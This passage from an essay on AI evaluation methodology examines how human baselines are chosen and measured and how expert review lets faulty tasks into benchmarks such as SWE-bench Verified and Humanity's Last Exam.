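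Most of that team worked at Google DeepMind, which chose a different comparison group two years later. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose to test systems on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. Their baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school degree). These people would get the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the AI system. By that standard, a fair comparison in the Hanoi dispute would have people write out their moves as text, with no disks to handle.

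Few people in such a sample could write a fugue. Burnell and colleagues would not necessarily exclude the task, because they want some tasks that test the limits of human ability, and they score a system by the share of people it outperforms. But the sample will usually miss very rare abilities. If one person in 100,000 can do something, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of including anyone who can. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will capture everything people can do. They also prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's highest score as a standard, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

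One public bet tests AI against a mix of reference groups. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for AI. Under the terms set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, as ones to expect of ordinary adults, and two, such as writing persuasive legal briefs, as requiring human experts. They describe the other four as close to the limits of the most proficient people. These include producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

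A system that could do all the ordinary and expert tasks would complete six, so Brundage would still lose unless it also did two of the hardest. Almost no person could do all eight. Larry McMurtry comes unusually close, with a Pulitzer for *Lonesome Dove* and a shared Oscar for the screenplay of *Brokeback Mountain*, but he would also have needed to write the legal briefs and more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. A referee judging parity with average adults would veto at least six of the ten tasks.

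This does not make the bet unfair, because Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence in a machine. They do not say that a system with seven falls short of people, nor would that follow. The conditions are also generous, since the judges may allow about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

Marcus and Brundage had agreed on every task, but an outside expert, the mathematician Daniel Litt, still raised concerns about one of them. The task was to convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. In response, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or that can be connected to them with a limited amount of extra reading. A veto would have removed the task instead of narrowing it.

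### A single task and a whole exam

A referee who rules on tasks one at a time can approve every question in an exam that no person could pass. Suppose specialists in a hundred fields each write one question that anyone in their own field can answer. If each specialist can also answer one in twenty of the other questions, each will score about six out of a hundred, far below a pass mark of 50. Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, has much the same structure.

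A system that scores 40 on such an exam has done something no individual can do, but it has still failed most of the questions. Both can be true under the same referee's rulings. The score is well below what the hundred specialists could achieve by dividing up the questions, so the evaluator has to say whether the system is being compared with one person or with a group.

Some of the difficulty remains even when one person could do any one of the tasks, because small risks of failure add up over an exam as they do over the constraints of a single request. The revised mathematics task in the bet requires success on all 20 papers. An expert with a 95% chance of converting each proof correctly would have only a 36% chance of converting all 20.

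Burnell and colleagues combine abilities in a similar way in their profiles. They describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the people in the sample, which is true for each faculty separately. But if the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share is higher, but still well below half.

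Morris and colleagues write that an evaluator can show a system has not reached a given level of AGI by finding tasks that "people can typically do" and the system cannot. Applied strictly, this rule would disqualify people too, since almost everyone is bad at something that most others can do. Partly for this reason, Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%. An evaluator in an adversarial test searches for such weaknesses, so the referee should rule on the pass mark as well as on each task.

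## How a referee can know what people can do

Once the evaluator has named a reference group, the referee needs evidence of what its members can do. The best evidence is a human baseline on the task itself, because the referee can then count successes rather than estimate them. Baselines on similar tasks come next, followed by records of what people have done. The referee's unaided judgement is the weakest evidence, though it is all Riedl's test requires.

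| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline on the same task | Roughly what share of such people succeed under the stated conditions | What other people could do, or the same people with more time or a better reason to try |
| Human baseline on a similar task | A plausible range for the success rate | Whether the differences make the new task easier or harder |
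| Records of past achievements | That at least one person has done it | How many others could, or that an unrecorded feat is impossible |
| Unaided expert judgement | That a request contradicts itself or is plainly absurd | How many people would succeed at a borderline task |

This order suits a referee who wants to know how many people can do something. If the question is whether anyone can, a record may be more useful than a baseline. *Gadsby*, for example, shows that a person can write a novel without the letter *e*. If a hundred randomly chosen adults tried to write one and all failed, the referee would learn only that probably fewer than 3% of adults can do it. But records help only a referee who knows about them, and people can badly underestimate each other. In a 1991 contest, a judge mistook a woman for a machine because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

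Baselines from similar tasks take little work to obtain because someone has already collected the data. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioural experiments from psychology, takes 24 of its 31 human baselines directly from the data of earlier studies. No public data existed for its visual recognition task, so the researchers used the statistics in the original publication. Their own images are probably easier than the photographs in that study, so people would likely beat the borrowed baseline. This makes the AI agents look better against people than they should. A referee who borrowed the same figure would think the task harder for people than it is, which might lead to a wrongful veto.

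### What makes a baseline usable

About half of the 101 benchmark reports in the *HumanVQA* audit gave no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people it was based on, and the remaining 21 gave both.

The conditions under which people are tested matter as much as the number of people tested. *HumanVQA* tested 153 participants with questions about 960 images. Every participant saw some images for only 80 milliseconds and learned the question afterwards. For other images, they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Online participants answered 67% correctly in the first condition and 81% in the second, and on one benchmark the gap reached 24 points. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 outscored people in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

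One benchmark in that study, V\*, asks about small details in large images. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in the *HumanVQA* experiment reached only 60.6% at best, on two-choice questions where guessing would score 50%. The researchers suggest that some of the details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen. A referee who relied on the published figure would approve these questions, while one who relied on the new figure might veto them. To tell who was right, they would need to know what the participants could see.

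Current guidance is therefore to match the conditions and describe them fully. *HumanVQA* recommends that people see the question first, work at their own pace, and get the same items, answer options and scoring as the model. Burnell and colleagues also ask for the same instructions and access to tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under this standard, testers should report who the participants were, how they recruited them and drew out their best performance, how the participants scored, and how their test differed from the AI's. Testers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

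Few baselines meet such demands. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 of them and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI. Sampling is a problem even for large, careful programmes. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the international school tests PISA and TIMSS underrepresent the world's variation in education, so a claim of "human-level" ability based on them can be miscalibrated.

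*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that tests judgement in choosing research experiments, shows how much work a matched baseline takes for specialist tasks. It recruited 24 people with research experience in the subject of their task and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a good way to find out what an expert can do, but it tends to overstate what a typical expert can do, because the better of two randomly chosen experts has a 75% chance of being above the median.

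### Questions tagged as easy

Humanity's First Exam is the best recent test of how well people who set tasks can judge their difficulty, because its reviewers had tagged every question as easy before Kelly and colleagues gave it to four people. The trial covered 315 seeds, the original questions from which the team made variants. Participants had no time limit but could not use calculators, web search or AI.

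They got 80.3% of the 1,260 answers right, so about one in five was wrong on questions that reviewers had called easy. All four people correctly answered 159 questions, and three of the four correctly answered another 92. The other 64 questions failed the three-of-four rule.

The tags were clearly too optimistic, but the reason is debatable. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the person and four to a fault in the question or its answer. On one question, about an event that had never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. On another, which asked for the capital letters in a sentence, three of four left out or added a letter. If a human-parity test counts a model's careless slips as failures, it has to count people's slips too, so the second task can't be called easy just because most of these people could presumably have got it right with more care.

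It is also uncertain which questions were too hard. If all 315 had been equally difficult, with every person having an 80.3% chance of success, about 56 would still have failed the three-of-four rule by bad luck, close to the actual 64. The questions did differ somewhat in difficulty, since 159 had four correct answers and equal difficulty would have produced about 131. But many of the 64 were probably no harder than questions that passed. The trial gives good evidence about the reviewers' judgement overall and much weaker evidence about any single question.

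After the human trial, an audit removed another 115 questions, all of which had passed the trial, and left 136. A task can therefore pass a human trial and still be faulty. Some of the faults were in variants, which nobody in the trial had attempted. Others may have been in questions where people happened to give the answer in the key.

Human accuracy on the 136 seeds that remained after filtering was 90.8%. This overstates how well people do, because the team calculated it from the same answers it had used to choose the questions. Even if all the questions had been equally difficult, discarding those with fewer than three correct answers would have raised the apparent accuracy from 80% to about 88%. To get an unbiased baseline after filtering, a referee needs to test new people on the remaining questions.

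The study also shows why a referee should not use an AI system's failures to judge how hard a question is for people. Across 19 categories of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in images, where models were weak. The comparison is rough because the human figures cover all 315 seeds and the model figures only the final 136. The team also chose every question because it could make some model fail, so the correlation might differ for ordinary questions.

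In some kinds of work, tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks, and found that models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. In other kinds of work, an AI may fail at tasks that people find easy, so the referee cannot know whether a task an AI fails is hard for people without asking some people to try it.

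### How much four people can tell a referee

Panels of four are attractive because they are cheap. If a share *p* of the reference group can do a task, and the referee picks four members at random, the chance that at least three succeed is

4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴.

The first term covers the four ways exactly one person can fail, and the second covers all four succeeding. The table compares this rule with a more lenient one that requires two successes among ten people.

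| Share of people who can do the task | Accepted under "three of four" | Accepted under "two of ten" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 82% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 31% | 99% |
| 20% | 3% | 62% |
| 10% | Under 1% | 26% |

If a task counts as feasible when most people can do it, the three-of-four rule wrongly vetoes nearly one in five tasks that 80% of people can do. It also accepts about a third of those that only half can do. The two-of-ten rule almost never vetoes a task that half of people can do, but it accepts most tasks that only one in five can do. Neither rule is wrong in itself, because the first is a rough test of whether a task is easy and the second of whether more than a rare individual can do it.

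Unanimous results from a few people also leave the success rate uncertain. If *n* people all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 53% for four people and 26% for ten. So if four out of four people fail, the referee can rule out that 80% of people can do the task, but can't quite rule out that half can. If all four succeed, the true rate could be as low as 47%. To measure a rate near one half to within ten percentage points, the referee would need about a hundred people.

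All of this assumes that the testers are a random sample of the reference group and that they try. Testers often differ from that group, and some give up. A larger panel reduces the effect of luck but doesn't reduce either of these problems.

### "100% solvable by humans"

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of puzzle benchmarks for AI, has tested people on a larger scale than most. In its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the solver must work out a hidden rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Only two people had checked the private tasks used in its competitions, scoring 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024), a later study by other researchers, collected attempts by about ten to twelve people on each of the 800 public tasks.

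For the harder second version, the foundation did its own testing. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles and succeeded in 62% of those attempts. A puzzle could go forward only if at least two people had solved some part of it within two tries. In the final set, people succeeded in 66% of attempts, and each puzzle had been solved by at least two people. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that the average person scored 66%, but that the combined answers of five to ten people would include a correct answer to every question.

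The third version consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that about ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and that at least two had to complete every level on first sight. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. The foundation describes the result as "100% solvable by humans".

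ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists people's attempts at 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another, and only two of 12 finished a third. The true success rate for that third game could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and only ten games were finished by at least half of the people who tried them. The public games are easier than the private ones the foundation uses for official scores.

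"Solvable by humans" is therefore accurate, but *ARC-AGI-3* also calls its rule an "easy for humans" threshold, which is an overstatement. A referee who applied Riedl's average-person wording by requiring half of the testers to succeed would veto 15 of the 25 public games.

However, the failures may exaggerate the difficulty. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although nobody asked players to stop before 20 minutes. The bonus for each finished game gave players a reason to abandon hard games for easier ones, and the foundation excluded some who rushed through game after game. Many who gave up might have succeeded if they had continued, so a lenient rule makes sense.

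The trials also showed why people failed. When a game did not pass, the foundation returned it to its developer and looked at recordings to find where people got stuck. In one public game, two of 11 players never got past the second level, but most of the others finished. The foundation took this as a sign that the game had a steep start, not that it was too hard throughout. A referee could hardly have learned this from the rules alone.

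### Tasks that no tester completed

Long professional tasks are much harder to try out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, defining length as the time a skilled person needs. In the first version of this work, Kwa and colleagues measured human times for 148 of the 169 tasks, and researchers estimated the times for the other 21.

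Some of those estimates exist because every tester failed the task. When that happens, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher estimates the task's length, sometimes after consulting an expert, and the task stays in the test. Keeping it is easier to defend because Kwa and colleagues had confirmed that every task in their set was possible by having a person complete it at least once. That person was often a member of staff or worked under different conditions, so the result did not count towards the baseline. METR therefore relies on judgement only to estimate how long a task takes, and on an actual completion to show that a person can do it.

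METR had good reasons not to treat the testers' failures as proof. The testers were professionals with about five years' experience on average, yet fewer than half of them succeeded at many of the longer tasks. Some lacked the expertise a task required. Others seem to have got bored or been interrupted, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early to try a more promising task. If METR had scored the testers as it scores models, they would have had a 50% chance of success on tasks of about an hour and a half, although they could be paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the hour-and-a-half figure artificially low. A referee who vetoed every task that most testers failed would have removed many of the longest tasks, the ones that are difficult for the strongest systems.

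A task's difficulty also depends on who attempts it. In a small side experiment, METR gave real problems from its own software to outside contractors and to the people who maintained that software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81, and both did it perfectly. With a one-hour limit, that repair would be feasible for maintainers but not for contractors. Most of the difference probably came from knowing the software, so a referee cannot predict the difference from general programming skill.

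METR's current method page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that human testers generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. But measured human times become rare as tasks get longer. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

### How good are expert estimates?

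METR could check its time estimates for some tasks because a researcher had made them before anyone attempted the tasks. About 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length, as judged from the successful attempts. At that accuracy, a task estimated at eight hours would probably take between two and 32 hours, but about one task in five would fall outside its range.

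Yet a single measured attempt was not much more accurate than an expert's estimate, because skilled people differ so much in how long they take. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three. Most of the improvement comes from averaging repeated attempts. If the errors are independent, as METR assumes, the average of two successful attempts should usually be within a factor of two, and the average of four within a factor of about 1.6. A single attempt is still valuable to a referee, because if it succeeds it proves that the task is feasible.

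The check can cover only tasks that somebody finished. METR most needs it for the tasks that everyone failed, which an expert may be worse at judging.

An expert's knowledge of the subject can also be a handicap. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), the organisational researcher Pamela Hinds asked experts, people with intermediate experience and novices to predict how long novices would need for a complex task, such as learning to use a mobile phone. The experts underestimated the time, so their predictions were worse than those of the people with intermediate experience. Techniques meant to correct this bias did not help them much. Riedl's referee is in the same situation, as an expert who must judge what an average person can do. A referee with the same bias would approve requests that are too hard, as the reviewers of Humanity's First Exam did. Someone who learned the skill recently may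 better judge what beginners can do.

Knowing the people being tested helps less than one might expect in predicting what they can do. James Impara and Barbara Plake, in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998), asked 26 teachers to predict how their own students would do on each question of a district-wide science test. The teachers made one set of predictions for all their students and another for borderline students. Their predictions were more accurate for the whole group, but not highly accurate for either. The study tested the Angoff method, which many examining bodies use to set pass marks. In this method, expert panellists imagine a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, then estimate how such candidates would do on each question. A referee who imagines an "average human" does much the same thing, usually without having taught anyone in the reference group.

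Expert opinion can be useful despite the errors found in these studies. An estimate that is off by a factor of four is still good enough to distinguish a ten-minute job from one that takes a week, and teachers can generally pick out the hardest question on a test. The errors matter when a task is close to the limit, and an evaluator who searches for a system's weaknesses will often propose such tasks.

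### When to ask for a trial

A referee doesn't need a trial when a proof shows that the task is impossible, as with the haiku that must name all twelve months, or when a record such as *Gadsby* shows that the reference group can do it. The referee should ask for a trial when the ruling depends on how many people would succeed and neither a proof nor a record settles it. This is usually the case under the average-person threshold, where expert judgement is also least reliable.

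When a task is short, cost is no excuse for not testing people on it. The median question in Humanity's First Exam took people 1.5 minutes, so a panel of four needs about six minutes of work in total. Evaluators can also add a human baseline to an existing test. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) took 30 items from each of nine published benchmarks and collected 2,685 answers from 117 people, about ten per item, at $15 an hour. For an eight-hour professional task, four attempts would take 32 hours of skilled work, so the referee can reasonably ask for one successful completion by anyone in the reference group and rely on an estimate for the rest.

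The referee can also save effort by running trials only for tasks the system fails, since an unfair task does no harm if the system succeeds. In the earlier example of the Lovelace 2.0 Test, three evaluators made 19 requests, and the agent failed only four, including the impossible one. Panels of four would need 76 attempts to check every request but only 16 to check the failures. The testers should not know that the system failed, since this might lead them to expect a trick or give up early.

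Four testers are enough to start with. If all of them succeed, the referee can allow the task. If all of them fail after a real effort, a veto is reasonable in a test that asks only for what most people can do. If the results are split, the referee needs more testers. Two successes out of four happen about 15% of the time with a task that 80% of people can do, and 38% of the time with one that half can do, so the referee would often be wrong to rule on that result.

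The referee's work in a trial still includes choosing suitable testers and finding out why they failed. A tester who stopped after five minutes has shown little about the task, but if a tester worked for an hour and can point to two conflicting constraints, the referee may have a proof that the task is impossible.

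## How faulty tasks get past expert reviewers

Few test-makers try out every task on people. Most have experts referee the tasks, reading them and rejecting the bad ones. The experts' error rate is hard to measure because someone has to recheck the tasks they approved. Auditors have done this for two prominent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam. Both had passed a large expert review, yet the auditors found that at least one task in seven in each was faulty or in dispute.

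### Why faulty tasks collect among the failures

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the impossible ones made up more of the failures when the system was better. A formula gives their share in general. Suppose that a share *e* of the proposed tasks cannot be passed, because they are infeasible or defective, and that the rest are sound. A system that solves a share *s* of the sound tasks fails all the faulty ones and a share 1 − *s* of the sound ones. The faulty share of its failures is therefore

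*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)).

A referee reduces both parts of the denominator. If the referee catches 80% of faulty tasks and wrongly vetoes 10% of sound ones, then 0.2*e* replaces *e*, and the number of sound failures falls by 10%. The table assumes that 5% of proposed tasks are faulty. These calculations are illustrative and don't measure any real referee.

| Sound tasks the system solves | Faulty share of failures, no referee | Faulty share of failures, with the referee |
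|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 21% | 6% |
| 95% | 51% | 19% |
| 99% | 84% | 54% |

In every row, the referee divides the ratio of faulty to sound tasks among the system's failures by 4.5, whatever the system's ability. But that ratio doubles each time the system halves its failure rate on sound tasks. When the system solves 99% of sound tasks, the faulty share of its failures with a referee is slightly higher than the share without one when it solves 95%. The same referee may therefore be good enough for last year's systems but too lax for this year's.

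The calculation also assumes that a referee is equally likely to wrongly veto easy and hard tasks. But a referee is probably more likely to veto a hard task, and the system is more likely to fail it. If the referee wrongly vetoed 30% of the sound tasks that the system fails, the 19% figure would rise to 23%.

Some faults make a task too easy, for example when the grading covers only part of what the task requires. The system passes such tasks, so an evaluator looking for failures has little reason to examine them.

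### The 2024 review of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, consists of tasks made from past repairs to 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. The AI system receives the code as it stood before the repair, along with a user's report of the problem, and has to write its own repair. Hidden tests then grade the result. Some failed before the original repair and must now pass, while others check that the rest of the software still works.

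The projects' programmers wrote these tests to check their own repairs, often after discussions that the system cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that the library ignored a setting called "copy". The programmers decided to retire the setting, and the test requires a warning in the exact words they chose. A system would fail if it made the setting work or if it retired the setting with a differently worded warning.

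To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers assigned to each. Reviewers first had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. They rated two possible faults from 0 to 3: a vague problem statement, and tests that reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. Reviewers could also report any other major problem.

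OpenAI used the most severe of the three reviewers' ratings for each fault, so one objector was enough to remove a task. At least one reviewer objected to the problem statement in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160, after the review. It picked the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the longest ones as it could.

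OpenAI expected this rule to remove some sound tasks as well, and the scores of its model GPT-4o give a rough idea of how many. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 16% of those in the original benchmark, which implies that it solved about 8% of the removed tasks. If the faulty tasks were impossible and the sound ones were as hard as those that were kept, about a quarter of the removed tasks were sound. The estimate is crude because a system can sometimes pass a faulty task by guessing what the tests require.

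The review made the benchmark fairer. Scores rose afterward, but this could have been because the remaining tasks were easier, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores also rose within the difficulty groups, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks.

### What later audits of SWE-bench Verified found

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved brought the total to 10%.

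Brand and Denain judged strictly because they wanted an upper bound. They rejected one task because its description mentioned only negative hours, while the tests also covered negative minutes. They were also reassured that the projects' maintainers had accepted every original repair. But the maintainers had approved those repairs for their own software, without considering whether a stranger could work out from the user's report what the tests would require.

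OpenAI found many more faults in February 2026, when it audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the full 500. The true share of the 500 could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362.

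The two audits differ mainly in how often the reviewers found a fault. At Brand and Denain's rate of 14 in 40, the 138 tasks would have included about 48 faulty ones, just under 10% of the benchmark. The audits used different samples, and OpenAI has an interest in explaining its own model's failures. But OpenAI had more reviewers per task and 64 attempts at each task to draw on. An attempt that does everything the description asks for and still fails is direct evidence that the tests are wrong.

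The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a narrow test, one that only a particular way of solving the problem can pass. One of these tasks concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user wanted the diagrams to show the types declared for variables. The original repair included a helper function called "get_annotation", and the tests load it by that name. The task description does not mention the name, and a good solution does not need the function. A system that draws perfect diagrams without it fails before the tests check any diagrams.

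Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had wide tests, which check for behavior the description doesn't mention. In one of them, a function in the mathematics library sympy finds whole numbers *x* such that *x<sup>n</sup>* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. When *a* is a multiple of *p*, zero is a solution, but the function left it out. The task describes only this bug, but the original repair also fixed two other problems, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two problems. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had other faults.

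Both kinds of fault are easy to miss when reviewers can see the original repair, because it passes every test. A reviewer has to think of a different correct solution to notice a narrow test, and has to match every check to a sentence in the description to notice a wide one. The 2024 reviewers had time to study each project, but they were not necessarily experts on it.

The audit also sets an upper limit on the share of faulty tasks that the 2024 panel caught. The panel removed about 1,160 tasks and approved at least 82 faulty ones, so even if every removal was justified, it caught at most 93% of the faulty tasks. That would be a good result for a review of this size, yet about one in six of the approved tasks was faulty. This share was high because the original pool contained so many faulty tasks. If a quarter of the removals were mistakes, about 56% of the original 1,699 tasks were faulty.

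If no system could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which left little room for improvement. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### The same problem in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but they also come from the history of existing software. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it in two ways, both starting with an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts.

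In one audit, AI agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and search the surrounding code, which often clarifies a vague instruction. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This audit found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other audit, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The estimate of about 30% that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation lies between these two figures.

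The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. That difference of 5.3 points is most of the gap between the two totals.

Both totals are uncertain. The engineers and agents did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, which may contain more faults. But the engineers saw only suspicious tasks, which may have made them more inclined to find faults.

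Models can pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%, but the best one scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these probably had tests that accepted incomplete work. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original repair. So *e* in the formula is smaller than the share of broken tasks, and the benchmark's faults raise scores as well as lower them.

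### Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam screened out questions that AI models could answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes the process. Nearly 1,000 specialists submitted questions with answers, and the organisers' software put each question to several leading models. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 reached expert review. The organisers eventually published 2,500 questions and kept others private.

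Questions with wrong answer keys are more likely to pass this filter, because a model that answers correctly will disagree with the key. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that no model gave the same wrong answer. All 3,500 would pass the filter, and they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The real figures are unknown, partly because contributors could revise a question and try again.

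The organisers also offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with a question in the exam could become a co-author of the paper. These rewards attracted qualified people, but they also gave contributors whose questions had defeated every model less reason to ask whether the models might be right.

Much therefore depended on the reviewers, who all had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, one to three of them graded each question and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. But reviewers did not have to verify the full justification for an answer if this would take more than five minutes, according to an earlier version of the organisers' paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). An expert can see in five minutes whether a question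 is clear and has a definite answer, but confirming that the official answer to a research-level question is correct often takes much longer.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human reviewers and AI analysis of the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the questions had incorrect or misleading answers. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

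In their 2026 paper, the organisers gave lower figures. They recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve samples of 200 questions in two rounds, with corrections to the exam in between. Where a student disagreed with the official answer, the students, organisers and question writers discussed it until they agreed. The organisers estimated a final disagreement rate of 15.4%, which they describe as in line with other well-known benchmarks. In biology, chemistry and health, a further review with several experts per question gave a rate of about 18%. This rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when the organisers counted every question to which even one expert objected.

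The organisers' explanation for the difference is partly convincing. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper. A lone reviewer without that knowledge might have called a sound question wrong. The organisers also point out that some answers come from the contributors' own experiments and are hard to check in the literature. This may explain why outsiders objected, but it also means that an outside referee could not have confirmed those answers. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, whereas some critics looked for evidence that would settle an open question. Even if the organisers are right on all these points, their own figure for these subjects is still nearly one question in five.

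*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts checked each question, its answer and its explanation, several AI models made eight attempts at it, and the team's own experts made the final decision. The team approved 668 questions as released, revised 1,143, with two independent groups of experts proposing corrections for each, and left 689 unresolved.

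| Check | Questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers' own audit | Two samples of 200 | 15.4% in dispute after the second round |
| FutureHouse, as reported by The Decoder | Chemistry and biology | About 29% incorrect or misleading |
| The organisers' further review | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% in dispute, or 25% if one objector is enough |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 27% sound as released, 46% revised, 28% unresolved |

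The last row overstates the exam's faults, because many revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. The number that changed the question or answer can be estimated from the models' results. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, but only about 10 points on the whole exam. The other questions were the same as before, so the overall gain must come from the changed ones, which would make up about 26% of the exam. Most other models' results give nearly the same figure. This estimate covers only questions without images. If those with images are similar, about 650 questions had a fault that could affect scores, in addition to any among the 689 unresolved ones.

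That estimate depends on the corrections being right. Zhai and colleagues used models' attempts to help find suspicious questions, and models also proposed some of the corrections. If the experts sometimes deferred to a model that was wrong, the new answer key would favour models, and part of the gain would be spurious.

One of the corrections shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from an unstated assumption. The question was about speculative decoding, a technique for running language models faster in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than all of it, because a computer rounds numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to all of it, because the question was about the method and not the hardware.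 An engineer who had watched such a system run might have defended the original answer.

### Panels of referees

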